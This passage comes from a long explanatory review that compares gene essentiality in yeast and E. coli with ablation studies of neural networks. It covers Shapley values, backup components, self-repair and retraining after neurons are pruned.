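g3 gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3 of the growth, or about 6.7. g1 and g2 get 1/6 each, or about 1.7. Single knockouts give g1 and g2 nothing.

The Shapley value divides a system's total performance among its parts. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) list four properties that only this division has together. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal shares, and a part that never makes a difference gets nothing. Fourth, if a researcher adds two measures of performance together, each part's share of the new measure is the sum of its two old shares. These properties make the division fair, which is a different aim from finding the parts a cell can't live without.

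### Sampling orders and predicting missing results

There are too many orders of 619 genes to test them all, but a random sample gives a good estimate of each gene's average contribution. The experimenter removes the genes one at a time in a random order and measures growth after each removal. Each order gives one contribution for every gene and takes only 619 measurements. Deutscher and colleagues used between 100,000 and a million simulated knockouts, or roughly 160 to 1,600 orders.

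They also defined a version for laboratories that can delete only a few genes at once. It averages a gene's contribution over the positions where at most k genes are missing, including the gene itself. With k = 1, this is an ordinary single knockout. In the toy cell, g1 gets 0 with k = 1, 1/4 with k = 2, and 1/6, the full Shapley value, with k = 3. When k is small, the shares may not add up to the total. For yeast, Deutscher and colleagues needed k between 4 and 10, depending on the function.

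When experiments are expensive, a researcher can instead measure some combinations and predict the others. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, fitted a regression to the measured combinations, used it to predict the missing ones, and calculated Shapley values from the completed set. They argue that the Shapley values are more accurate than the individual predictions because each value averages over many predictions. That holds only if the regression's errors are not all in the same direction.

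### One analysis for yeast genes and worm neurons

Kaufman and colleagues applied this analysis to both gene knockouts and the ablation of real neurons. The knockout experiments covered five genes that help yeast copy damaged DNA, and measured how many cells survived ultraviolet light relative to normal yeast. The laboratory had tested 21 of the 32 combinations. When tested by leaving out one measured combination at a time, the regression explained 79.6% of the variance.

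The two largest shares went to RAD18, which helps to modify a ring-shaped protein that slides along the DNA, and REV3, which encodes an alternative copying enzyme. The other three genes encode proteins that may load such rings onto DNA. One of them, CTF18, had a share of only 4%. Kaufman and colleagues then reduced the results to a formula without CTF18:

survival = RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3 × RAD24 + 0.15 REV3 × ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24 × ELG1)

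Each gene counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is missing. With all four present, survival is 1. Without RAD18 it is 0, and without REV3 it is 0.39. Each product in the formula is nonzero only when all its genes are present, so the Shapley value splits it equally among them. RAD18 gets 42.5% of the total, REV3 24.7%, RAD24 18.5% and ELG1 14.3%.

The formula is more informative than the shares. Since RAD24 and ELG1 still help when REV3 is missing, Kaufman and colleagues proposed that another copying enzyme in yeast can do the job, and they named a candidate. They also noticed that REV3 supports some survival without any of the loading proteins, which suggests that something else can load the ring. Neither idea follows from REV3's share of about a quarter.

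For the worm *C. elegans*, they reanalysed experiments in which biologists had destroyed pairs of sensory neurons with a laser and recorded how often the worms found a chemical attractant. The analysis covered eight pairs of neurons and four attractants. The ASE pair had the largest share for every attractant, which agreed with the original study. The ASH pair had a negative share, meaning that worms found the attractants more often, on average, without it. This is plausible because later experiments showed that ASH helps worms avoid toxic chemicals.

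The worm results depend heavily on the regression. Biologists had tested only 31 of the 256 combinations, so the regression predicted the rest, about 88% of the data used to calculate the shares. It explained 65% to 80% of the variance, depending on the attractant.

### Why backups hardly count towards growth

Deutscher and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis on the yeast model, where they could simulate as many knockouts as they needed. They counted a gene as contributing if its Shapley value was statistically distinguishable from zero. Besides growth, they tested the cell's ability to make each of 41 products, such as amino acids and lipids.

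| | Single knockouts | Multiple knockouts |
|---|---|---|
| Genes that contribute to growth | 131 | 215 |
| Essential genes' share of the total contribution to growth | 96% | 94.8% |
| Genes that contribute to at least one product | 148 | 341 |
| Links between a gene and a product | 970 | over 2,600 |

The paper says that single knockouts miss about 33% of the genes that contribute to growth, but by its own counts they miss 84 of the 215 genes, or 39%.

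These 84 genes have very small shares, while the 101 essential genes account for almost all of the growth. But for some individual products, single knockouts found only 20% of the contributing genes, and those genes accounted for only 40% of the total contribution. Deutscher and colleagues explain the difference by pointing out that a cell must make every one of these products to grow, so a gene that is essential for any product is essential for growth.

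The toy cell shows the same effect. If we measure only whether the cell can make B, g3 is irrelevant and g1 and g2 each get half the total. If we measure growth, g3 gets 2/3 and g1 and g2 get 1/6 each. In a cell with 101 essential genes and one pair like g1 and g2, each gene in the pair would get about 0.01% of the growth, roughly a hundredth of an essential gene's share.

With 101 essential genes among 619, a random series of deletions reaches an essential gene after about six deletions on average. Growth then falls to zero, and no later deletion can lower it. A backup gene gets credit only if its partner is deleted first and both are deleted before any essential gene, which rarely happens. A tiny share of growth is therefore weak evidence that a gene does little. Measuring products separately is a better way to find out what it does.

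All these results describe the model, so some of the 84 extra genes may be backups that the living cell doesn't use.

### Shapley values in artificial networks

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single removals with Shapley values in a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. They estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings of the network's parts. The intact network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play.

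Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of any neuron, although removing it alone had little effect. Removing only the loop through which it inhibits itself did more damage than any other single removal, including removal of the whole neuron, which also removes the loop.

Neuron 0 is the output for "do nothing". Another neuron, labelled −4, excites it, and the loop suppresses neuron 0. Without the loop, neuron 0 is selected too often and the player stops acting. Cutting the input from neuron −4 as well lets the player move again. That input has a negative Shapley value because it does harm whenever the loop is missing, although cutting it in the intact network changes almost nothing.

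Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single removals give a biased picture. Removing one neuron at a time does miss the competition between the loop and the input. But the network plays about as well without neuron 0, so neuron 0 isn't essential, even though it has the highest Shapley ranking.

Dixit and colleagues used the same method on a much larger network, the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Each of its 32 layers has eight alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and uses two of them for each token. Estimating shares for all 256 experts from 1,000 random orders took just under nine days on one processor.

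To check the ranking, Dixit and colleagues removed experts according to their shares in arithmetic and tested the model on the GSM8K school mathematics problems. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%. Removing one high-ranked expert lowered it by about as much, and removing the top 40 brought it to zero. The ranking therefore separates important experts from unimportant ones, though a ranking from single removals might have done so too. They acknowledge that the shares alone can't show which experts depend on each other or overlap. A researcher has to test pairs of experts to find that out.

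### Searching for the backups of a known part

If an experimenter already knows the main part, finding its backups takes far fewer tests. Gong and colleagues remove the known parts, which they call the primary set, and look for other parts whose removal now matters more than it did before. Their method, conditional co-ablation, gives each candidate u the score

score(u) = E(z_P − z_P+u) − E(z_0 − z_u)

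Here z_0 is the list of logits from the intact network, and z_u, z_P and z_P+u are the lists after ablating u, the primary set, and both together. E measures the size of a change in the logits as its variance across tokens, weighted by the intact network's probability for each token and averaged over the prompts. A change that raises every logit equally has size zero, because it doesn't alter the probabilities.

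We can compute the score for the toy cell by using lost growth in place of E. Let g1 be the primary set. Removing g2 lowers growth by 10 once g1 is gone and by 0 when g1 is present, so g2 scores 10. Removing g3 lowers growth by 10 either way, so g3 scores 0. The subtraction therefore gives a high score to the backup, g2, but not to g3, which was important all along. With lost growth, the score is also the interaction between the candidate and the whole primary set. Gong and colleagues prove a matching result for logits, that the change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of its interactions with every subset of the primary set.

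They also prove that measurements on the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. For example, suppose P is 2, D and N are both 1, and the network outputs the larger of P and D, regardless of N. D and N have the same activation, and slightly changing or ablating either one leaves the output at 2. But once P is ablated, ablating D lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating N still has no effect.

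This proof covers activations, slopes and single ablations, each measured one part at a time. It doesn't cover methods that examine the weights, and it applies only to backups that are completely dormant. The experiments with graded doses showed that many real backups are at least slightly active.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the Mary-and-John circuit, with the three name movers as the primary set. Ablating these heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating them together with the eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. The test was to pick out those eight from the other 141 heads:

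| Ranking method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method in the intact network | 0.665 |
| Best method that looks only at the network without the name movers | 0.767 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The comparison somewhat favours conditional co-ablation because Wang and colleagues also found the eight backups by ablating the name movers, so the method partly repeats the experiment that produced the labels. A measure closer to theirs scores higher, at 0.971, but unlike conditional co-ablation, it requires specifying which two names are competing.

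Two further tests are more convincing. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers. Using the 16 best matches as primary sets gave an average AUROC of 0.40, worse than guessing. The method therefore responds to which heads are missing, not just to damage. The researchers also ablated the name movers while holding eight other heads at their normal outputs, which stops those heads from compensating. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90 when the eight were the method's top-ranked heads, 0.57 when they were the known backups and about 0.27 when they were random heads.

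Results for other behaviours are weaker. The scores agreed with measured compensation in 11 of 12 test cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other language models, adding the method's top heads to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads. It worked better than adding the next most active heads of the same type, a stronger alternative, in five of the eight.

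The method needs only two ablations per candidate. Its main limitation is that someone has to supply the primary set. Self-repair can make the set difficult to choose, because an experimenter who saw only the loss of 0.28 might never have picked the name movers.

### Learning importance from random removals

Some methods train a model to predict which parts can be removed, instead of working through a list of experiments. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this for pieces of a network's weights rather than for heads or neurons. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction in the activations and writes to another. A second network assigns each piece an importance between 0 and 1 for each token.

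Training tests these values by random ablation, multiplying each piece by a random number between its importance and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount or disappear. Training penalises both changes in the network's output and high importance, so the second network is trained to mark as many pieces as removable as it can while changing the output little.

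Removing all the unimportant pieces together in a single test would be easier, but it could miss pieces that cancel. If two pieces push the output equally far in opposite directions, removing either one alone changes the output, but removing both does not. Bushnaq and colleagues want both pieces to count as important, so they require the unimportant pieces to be removable in any combination. In the toy cell, this rule stops g1 and g2 from both counting as unimportant. The shortest list of important genes that satisfies the rule is g3 plus either g1 or g2.

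However, random removals are a poor way to find large groups of backups. If five pieces can replace one another, a random draw shrinks all five to less than a tenth of their strength only once in 100,000 draws. The group's 2025 method, stochastic parameter decomposition, relied on random draws. The newer method adds an adversary, which adjusts the ablations step by step to do as much damage as possible while ablating only pieces marked as unimportant.

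Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of about 10,000 pieces in use, the method marked an average of 205 as important for any one token. With random ablation of the others, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, which amounts to giving the correct token about 12% less probability. The adversary did far more damage:

| Steps the adversary takes | KL divergence from the original model |
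|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

So some sets of pieces are vital even though each piece in them was judged unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues want more resistance to adversarially chosen sets than this, but not complete resistance, because an adversary can combine many tiny, accidental effects into a large one. They haven't settled how much resistance is enough. Until they do, "unimportant" means that a piece is safe to remove in typical combinations.

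Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, also train on random removals, but learn a ranking of the components. At each step, their program picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k components with the highest scores, and replaces the others with values from a different prompt. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the original behaviour. Because k keeps changing, the result is a series of circuits, each containing all the smaller ones.

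This method ranks first for finding circuits on the *MIB* benchmark, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score averages the fraction of the behaviour that circuits of different sizes preserve, so 5.6 means that the circuits show the behaviour much more strongly than the full model does, presumably because they leave out components that oppose the answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this fraction can go far above 1. They add a measure of how often the right answer scores higher than the wrong one, and their method does well on that too.

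A ranking also treats backups arbitrarily. In the toy cell, the best two-gene circuit is g3 with either g1 or g2. Whichever of g1 and g2 is left out ranks last, as an irrelevant gene would, even though it would work equally well in the circuit.

### Searches that assume more removal means more harm

After ranking the parts, researchers often look for the smallest number of top-ranked parts whose removal breaks the behaviour. They can find it in few tests by repeatedly halving the range. If removing the top 64 breaks the behaviour, they test 32; if removing 32 doesn't, they test 48. This works only if removing more parts never restores the behaviour once it has broken.

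Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, checked this assumption in four language models by testing every length of the list. The components were single neurons and single channels of attention heads, ranked by their contribution to the predicted token. For 11% to 28% of the predictions that changed at all, a smaller removal changed the answer but some larger one restored it. The halving search still found the right number for 84% to 100% of predictions, depending on the model. When it was wrong, its number was too high, by up to 25 components in one Llama model. These percentages are rough because each comes from only 25 to 37 predictions.

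The medians look normal despite the errors. Oskin attributes the errors to shared inputs, because removing one component changes what the others receive, so each further removal acts on a different network. The loop in the Space Invaders network is a small example of this. Testing every length in turn takes more work but avoids the problem.

Searching for a sufficient set by adding parts can fail in a similar way. In the Llama model, Oskin kept sets of about 150, 280, 590 and 1,700 components and zeroed the rest at the position of the prediction. The model still gave its original answer in 12%, 12%, 0% and 38% of cases, respectively. Keeping more components sometimes preserved the answer less often, so a researcher who stops when a set fails can't assume that larger sets would fail too.

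### A large share does not make a part essential

An essential part can have the same Shapley value as a nonessential one. For example, suppose two cells each have only two genes and grow at a rate of 10. The first cell needs both genes to grow, while the second needs only one of them, and either will do. Every gene in both cells has a Shapley value of 5, but only the first cell's genes are essential.

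| | Growth needs both genes | Either gene is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing one gene | 10 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each gene | 5 | 5 |
| Extra loss from removing a gene once the other is gone, compared with removing it first | −10 | +10 |
| Smallest set that supports growth | both genes | either gene |

Every gene here has a share of one half, although both genes are essential in the left-hand cell and neither is essential in the right-hand one. Shares can be just as misleading when we compare functions. An essential gene in the yeast model has just under a 1% share of growth, because almost all of it is split among 101 genes. A gene with one isoenzyme and no other partners would have a 50% share, even though the cell could lose it without harm.

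Shapley values help decide which parts to study first, because they give some credit to backups that single removals miss. Telling whether a part is essential or a backup still requires removing it alone and together with other parts.

Oskin's counts show that the number of components that matter for a single prediction can vary widely with the test used. In a network with the design of GPT-2 small and 46,080 components, a median of 53 components supplied 90% of the net push towards the predicted token. Removing the top 13 together was enough to change the prediction, though this doesn't show that any one of them is essential. Keeping just 8 at that position preserved it. Other sets could also preserve it, and when Oskin repeated the search from a random starting point, a fifth of the new sets shared no components with the originals.

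## Need before and after the network adapts

A bacterium that can't grow right after losing a gene may grow a week later, and a neural network that fails without half its neurons may recover with more training. Whether a part counts as essential therefore depends on how long the experimenter waits and what can change in the meantime.

| When need is measured | Living cell | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
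| At once | fluxes elsewhere have not yet changed | later components stay at their normal outputs |
| After readjustment, with the same parts | the cell reroutes its fluxes and turns genes up or down | later components respond to their changed inputs |
| After the parts have changed | mutations spread through the population | further training changes the weights |

The cell with two food routes, from the comparison of FBA and MOMA, grows at different rates as it adapts to losing r1. The intact cell grows at 10 by sending all 10 units of its food through r1. When r1 disappears, growth is 0 until food starts to flow through the less efficient r2. The cell then grows at about 4.1 if it behaves as MOMA assumes. Once it has evolved to send all 10 units through r2, it grows at 6, as FBA predicts. If it also evolves to take up 15 units, it grows at 9. With a 50% cut-off, r1 is essential until the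 cell evolves and dispensable afterward.

### Why FBA can be wrong about a fresh mutant and right about an evolved one

FBA ignores regulation, but a new mutant still regulates its enzymes much as the intact cell did, so it may make too little of an enzyme it now needs. *Diagnosis and mitigation of the systemic impact of genome reduction* gives this reason for mismatches between models and altered cells. The cells probably need mutations in their regulation and metabolism before they can grow as predicted. A laboratory screen tests the mutant only under its existing regulation.

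Some mutants hardly need to evolve to recover their growth. In *Growth Adaptation of gnd and sdhCB Escherichia coli Deletion Strains*, McCloskey, Xu and colleagues (2018) blocked a different central pathway in each of two strains. Both strains rerouted their fluxes and grew almost as fast as they had before the deletion.

Losing pgi, which encodes an enzyme near the start of sugar breakdown, does much more damage. *Genetic Basis of Growth Adaptation of Escherichia coli after Deletion of pgi* reports on ten populations without the gene that evolved on glucose for 50 days. Their growth rate rose 3.6-fold, from about 0.14 to 0.50 per hour, while intact *E. coli* grows at 0.69. If a gene counts as essential when losing it cuts growth below half the normal rate, pgi is essential in the fresh mutant and dispensable in the evolved one. The evolved mutants grow at 72% of the original intact strain's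 rate, but the intact strain also reaches 0.79 per hour when it evolves, and about 63% of that rate is the fairer measure of their recovery.

In 2004, Stephen Fong and Bernhard Palsson evolved a set of *E. coli* deletion strains and compared their final growth rates with FBA predictions. The predictions were right in most cases, according to the review *Current Understanding of the Formation and Adaptation of Metabolic Systems*. In *Identification of Genome-Scale Metabolic Network Models Using Experimentally Measured Flux Profiles*, Herrgård, Fong and Palsson (2006) examined the exceptions, which they describe as a small fraction of the strains. They studied two evolved lines for each of three deleted genes, pgi, ppc and tpi. After 45 to 50 days of evolution, the predicted growth rates were still too high by an average of 22%.

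For the five lines that grew more slowly than predicted, Herrgård and colleagues searched for reactions whose removal from the model would bring its predictions closest to the measured growth and internal fluxes. Removing up to four reactions cut the error by an average of 48%. The genes for these reactions were often less active than in normal cells, though in two of the five lines this could have been chance. So regulation may still have been slowing the growth of some lines after seven weeks.

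Agreement with the prediction can also be temporary. Herrgård and colleagues describe an engineered lactate-producing strain that matched the FBA prediction after 20 days of evolution. After 60 days, three separate lines of it were growing 18% to 32% more slowly than predicted.

### The right growth rate by the wrong route

A model can predict a cell's growth rate correctly even if the cell doesn't use the predicted fluxes. Fong, Nanchen and colleagues (2006), in *Latent pathway activation and increased pathway capacity enable Escherichia coli adaptation*, measured the internal fluxes of evolved knockouts. The mutants first rerouted their fluxes, then activated idle pathways and increased the capacity of others.

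Harcombe, Delaney and colleagues (2013), in *The Ability of Flux Balance Analysis to Predict Evolution of Central Metabolism*, compared fluxes like these with FBA's predictions. For each of three genes, pgi, ppc and tpi, they used two lines that lacked the gene and had evolved for 600 to 800 generations. Growth had risen by 172% on average, and glucose uptake by 157%. FBA takes the uptake rate as an input, so it could not have predicted most of this improvement. In the example with two food routes, FBA gives a growth of 9 only if the modeller already knows that uptake has risen to 15.

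The internal fluxes moved closer to the FBA optimum in the lines without pgi and further from it in the other four. Harcombe and colleagues also calculated how much growth each strain's flux pattern allowed per unit of food, as a percentage of the model's maximum. They included populations of intact *E. coli* that had evolved on glucose for 50,000 generations or on lactate, a poor food, for 900. All nine populations that started at about 90% or below became more efficient. Of the 14 that started at 95% or above, 13 became slightly less efficient.

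FBA therefore predicts the direction of evolution best when a strain starts far from the optimum, though most of the evidence for this comes from the seven lactate populations. The fresh pgi mutant was already above 98% of the optimum. It grew slowly mostly because it took up little glucose.

### Grading essential genes by whether the cell can adapt

Screens usually stop after 24 or 48 hours, but some mutants need longer to grow. *Reframing gene essentiality in terms of adaptive flexibility* started with 38 *E. coli* genes that screens had found essential on minimal medium but a model had predicted to be dispensable. Deletion strains were available for 20 of them. Most of the other 18 are essential even in rich broth, so a strain lacking any one of those genes can't survive.

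The researchers moved the 20 strains from rich broth to minimal medium and watched them for up to two weeks. Eleven grew. They repeated the test on those eleven and sequenced the DNA of the cultures. Two strains grew without detectable mutations, five had mutations in every culture sequenced, and four had them in only some. The table shows the intact strain and five of the mutants.

| Deleted gene | Hours to reach half the final density | Mutations | Likely replacement |
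|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | none | |
| ubiE | 14 | none | a related compound does the missing product's job |
| thrA | 43 | every culture | more of an isoenzyme, MetL |
| ptsI | 100 | every culture | another way of taking up glucose |
| serB | 110 | every culture | side activity of HisB |
| proA | 190 | every culture | side activity of ArgE |

The study proposes three grades. A gene is non-essential if the mutant grows as it is, non-essential with mutations if the mutant grows only after acquiring further mutations, and conditionally essential if the mutant doesn't grow in that medium at all. Nine of the 20 genes were conditionally essential. The researchers counted the model's predictions as correct for all eleven strains that grew.

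Growth in the nine strains that acquired mutations doesn't show that the original knockouts could grow. A cell that has lost only thrA apparently can't grow until it acquires another mutation, so the screens' result was correct for the fresh mutant. But someone looking for an antibiotic target would want to know that bacteria can get around the loss in two days.

The grades also depend on how many chances the cells get to adapt. A larger flask contains more rare mutants, and a longer test gives them more time to take over. The experimenter can also keep alive a strain that cannot yet grow on its own while it adapts. In *Model‐guided development of an evolutionarily stable yeast chassis*, engineered yeast that needed glycine received it only for the first four rounds of culture, and regained the ability to grow without glycine as it evolved. The nine *E. coli* strains that never grew might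 have done so with more time or more mutations, as the researchers acknowledge. The result of 11 out of 20 is also not an estimate of how often cells can adapt to losing an essential gene, because a model had already predicted that all 20 could grow.

### Rescue by weak side activities

The thrA mutant recovered by the route the model predicted. In the evolved cultures, mutations either weakened the repression of metL or duplicated the region containing it. This gene encodes one of the two isoenzymes that normally can't make up for the loss of thrA. Its activity was 4.5 times normal in one sample and 2.2 times in another.

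The serB mutant recovered by a route that the model did not include. SerB carries out the last step in making serine. The model bypassed this step by making serine from glycine, but mutations in the evolved cultures suggested that they used HisB, an enzyme for making histidine that can also carry out SerB's reaction. The hisB gene was about 10 times as active as normal in one sample and about 13 times in another.

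The model correctly predicted that the cell could grow without serB, but for the wrong reason. Bernstein and colleagues later blocked the glycine route in a newer model. With that route blocked, the model correctly predicts that a fresh mutant cannot grow, but wrongly predicts the same for a mutant that has had a week to adapt.

In the proA mutant, damage to a second enzyme probably rescued the cell. ArgE normally helps to make arginine, but it can also turn an intermediate in that pathway into the proline precursor that ProA would have made. It usually makes too little of the precursor for the cell to grow. Four evolved cultures had mutations in argD, whose enzyme normally consumes the same intermediate. If ArgD works badly, the intermediate builds up, and ArgE can convert enough of it for the cell to grow.

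Models tend to leave out side activities this weak, which an intact cell has little use for. A cell without proA has ArgE from the start, but a screen that ends after two days would miss this backup. The study did not test each mutation separately in a fresh strain, so some of these explanations are still inferences.

### Most adaptation doesn't use an obvious backup

Szamecz, Boross and colleagues (2014), in *The Genomic Landscape of Compensatory Evolution*, ran a much larger experiment on yeast. They evolved 187 slow-growing strains, each missing one gene, for about 400 generations, with four populations per strain. They also evolved 22 populations of intact yeast as controls, because any strain may improve as it adapts to the laboratory.

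The mutants' fitness rose by 23% on average, compared with 5% for intact yeast. For 68% of the deleted genes, at least one population improved by more than general adaptation could explain. Szamecz and colleagues sequenced 41 evolved lines and found only one deletion for which the cells had clearly compensated by making extra copies of the missing gene's duplicate. The loss of a gene was also no easier to compensate for if the gene had a duplicate.

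The evolved cells also didn't return to their old state. Of the genes whose activity had changed after the deletion, typically only 10% to 30% moved significantly back towards normal. When researchers tested evolved populations in 14 environments, fitness had improved in 52% of cases and declined in 8%. A gene that has become dispensable in one medium may therefore still matter in another.

Even a large gain in growth may have little to do with the missing gene. *Modular epistasis and the compensatory evolution of gene deletion mutants* evolved 20 lines from each of 37 yeast strains and put some of the new mutations into yeast without a deletion. Many of these mutations helped that yeast too, while others compensated for a particular deletion.

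### Self-repair without training

In a neural network with fixed weights, all readjustment happens within one forward pass, so the effect measured by an ordinary ablation already includes any self-repair. Waiting and running the same prompt again normally gives the same result.

Ablating the five induction heads in each of Wang's six models removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the copying score. The models had no further training, so the remaining copying came from parts they already had.

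Wang also ablated the rest of each community while leaving the five heads in place. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the losses from the two separate ablations added up to well over the loss from removing the whole community. The other heads therefore seem to work together with the induction heads, perhaps by supplying information that these heads need. If they were backups, the two losses would add up to less than the loss from removing the whole community.

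### Retraining after neurons are removed

Training can change the parts themselves, as mutation does in a cell. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested this on small language models that they had trained to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words. They pruned the top half of the neurons by setting their weights to zero, and retrained the models on the same task.

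The table shows results for two of the models as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| | DistilBERT, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
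| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT could barely do the task without the pruned neurons, but it recovered almost completely after only two epochs of retraining. So the neurons were essential to the network before retraining, although a network with half as many neurons can do the task.

The results for DistilGPT2 are harder to interpret. Removing a random half of the neurons did far more damage than removing the ones that responded most to place names. Lo and colleagues suggest that random neurons are unlikely to represent concepts critical to the task, but if so, removing them should have done less damage. In this model, how strongly a neuron responds to place names seems to be a poor guide to whether it is needed for the task.

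DistilGPT2 also ended up better than before pruning. The original had trained on the task for only three epochs, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than recovery. Giving the intact network the same extra training would separate the two effects, as evolving intact yeast did for Szamecz and colleagues.

After retraining, the neurons that responded most to place names were in different layers. In DistilBERT, they had been most common in the last layer but were now most common two layers earlier. One neuron that had originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" still did after eight epochs, but it responded even more strongly to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Neurons that took over place names had often responded to similar words before, although Lo and colleagues warn that the relationship is loose. These measurements show only what neurons respond to, so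 a researcher would have to ablate neurons again to find out which ones the retrained network needs.

### When the original heads recover

A network can also lose an ability while keeping all its parts. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small on Mary-and-John sentences that ended in a random name. After three epochs, the name mover heads could no longer copy the right name. In one example, "Mary" was only about 1.35 times as probable as "Elizabeth", a name that wasn't in the sentence.

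The researchers then retrained the network on correct sentences, and the original mechanisms returned within a few epochs. This differs from DistilBERT, where other neurons took over. In this network, the damaged heads were still present and could be repaired, so their recovery doesn't show that the network could have worked without them.

Training an undamaged network can also change which heads are backups. When Chhabra and colleagues trained the intact network on correct sentences for three epochs, backup head 10.10 began to behave like a name mover. Its direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. A list of essential heads may therefore be out of date after further training.

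### Which claim each measurement supports

If a part has a large direct effect when the rest of the system is held fixed, the network currently uses that part. The network may still work without it, as GPT-2 small does without its three name mover heads.

To show that the present network needs a part, a researcher must ablate it, let later components respond, and find that the task still fails. The equivalent for a cell is a screen long enough for the cell to reroute its fluxes but too short for mutants to take over. DistilBERT's fall to 0.034 supports such a claim about the pruned neurons as a group.

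The broadest claim is that no similar network could do the task without the part. One network that recovers is enough to refute this, provided that the part stays removed. For example, pruned weights have to stay at zero during retraining, or retraining may restore the old neurons. A failure to recover is much weaker evidence for the claim, because more training or a different starting point might have led to recovery.

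With enough data, a damaged network may learn the task again from scratch, so recovery doesn't show that the remaining parts were already backups. Lo and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks that had lost random connections before any training became as accurate as complete ones, especially when the networks were large. A researcher could test for relearning from scratch by training a second network of the same pruned shape from random weights. If the damaged network recovers much faster than the second network learns, its remaining parts had kept something useful.

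## Whether the metabolic evidence carries over to neural networks

Nobody appears to have used metabolic knockouts to predict which parts of a neural network matter. A list of essential *E. coli* genes gives no reason to think one attention head matters more than another. But the two fields do share methods. For example, Kaufman and colleagues applied the same analysis to yeast genes and worm neurons.

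Most research that combines the two fields uses neural networks to predict the effects of gene knockouts. For example, *Graph Neural Network based Hierarchy-Aware Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs* (2026) uses a dataset of about 10 million pairs of deleted yeast genes. It does not examine which parts of the network itself are needed. Two other projects come closer to connecting the fields. One looks for synthetic lethality among neurons, and the other models a neural network's structure on that of a yeast cell.

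### Synthetic lethality in a worm's nervous system

Towlson and Barabási (2020), in *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, looked for neurons that the worm can lose singly but not together. They used a wiring diagram with 279 neurons and 95 muscle cells, and calculated how many muscles the touch-sensing neurons could control independently. The calculation uses the matrix

K = [CB, CAB, CA²B, …]

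Here A holds the connections between cells, B marks the touch neurons and C marks the muscles. Each additional factor of A corresponds to one more step in the signals' path. The rank of K, which is its number of independent rows, equals the number of muscles under independent control. In the intact worm, it is 89. Towlson and Barabási ablated a neuron by deleting it from the diagram, then recalculated the rank.

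Removing any one of 20 neurons lowered the rank, so these counted as essential. The researchers then tried every pair:

| Essential neurons in the pair | Pairs tested | Pairs whose removal reduces control |
|---|---|---|
| two | 190 | 190 |
| one | 5,180 | 5,180 |
| none | 33,411 | 58 |

One of the 58 pairs is the two neurons that sense touch at the rear, and removing both leaves no signal to measure. The other 57 are synthetic essential pairs. About 3.6 million tests that removed three neurons at a time found 46 more sets that were not predicted from removing one or two.

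In one of the pairs, VA09 and VA10, each neuron backs up the other by supplying a spare signal. Two muscles receive connections from only four neurons, which probably carry three independent signals. Removing either VA09 or VA10 leaves at least two signals, which is enough for two muscles, but removing both probably leaves only one. Elsewhere, six neurons supply four muscles, and removing any three of the six leaves too few signals. No neuron in that group has a particular partner, so a search limited to pairs would miss the group.

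A wiring diagram is a simplified description of the worm, as a metabolic model is of a cell. The rank measures what the touch neurons could control with suitable signals, much as FBA calculates how fast a cell could grow with suitable fluxes. When Towlson and Barabási published the pairs, nobody had tested them in living worms, and 30 of the 57 pairs included neurons with incomplete wiring data. Their method can't find cases where a second removal repairs the damage from the first, because removing a neuron never raises the rank.

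*Neural model generating klinotaxis behavior accompanied by a random walk* compares laser ablations in real worms with simulated ablations in ten networks that evolved to steer towards a chemical. Removing the ASE pair of sensory neurons abolished the steering, while removing only the left neuron did little harm, much as in real worms. The difference between left and right is better evidence than the first result, which was unavoidable because the simulated worm couldn't sense the chemical without the pair.

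### A neural network with the layout of a yeast cell

*Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2018) introduced DCell, a neural network from the Ideker Lab that predicts how fast yeast grows after gene deletions. Each of 2,526 known subsystems of the cell has its own group of neurons. A group takes input only from the groups for its subsystem's smaller parts, and sends output only to the groups for the larger systems that subsystem belongs to. The lab trained DCell on about 12 million growth measurements, mostly of yeast with two genes deleted. About a fifth of the subsystems, 484 in all, accounted for 80% of the importance for predicting growth.

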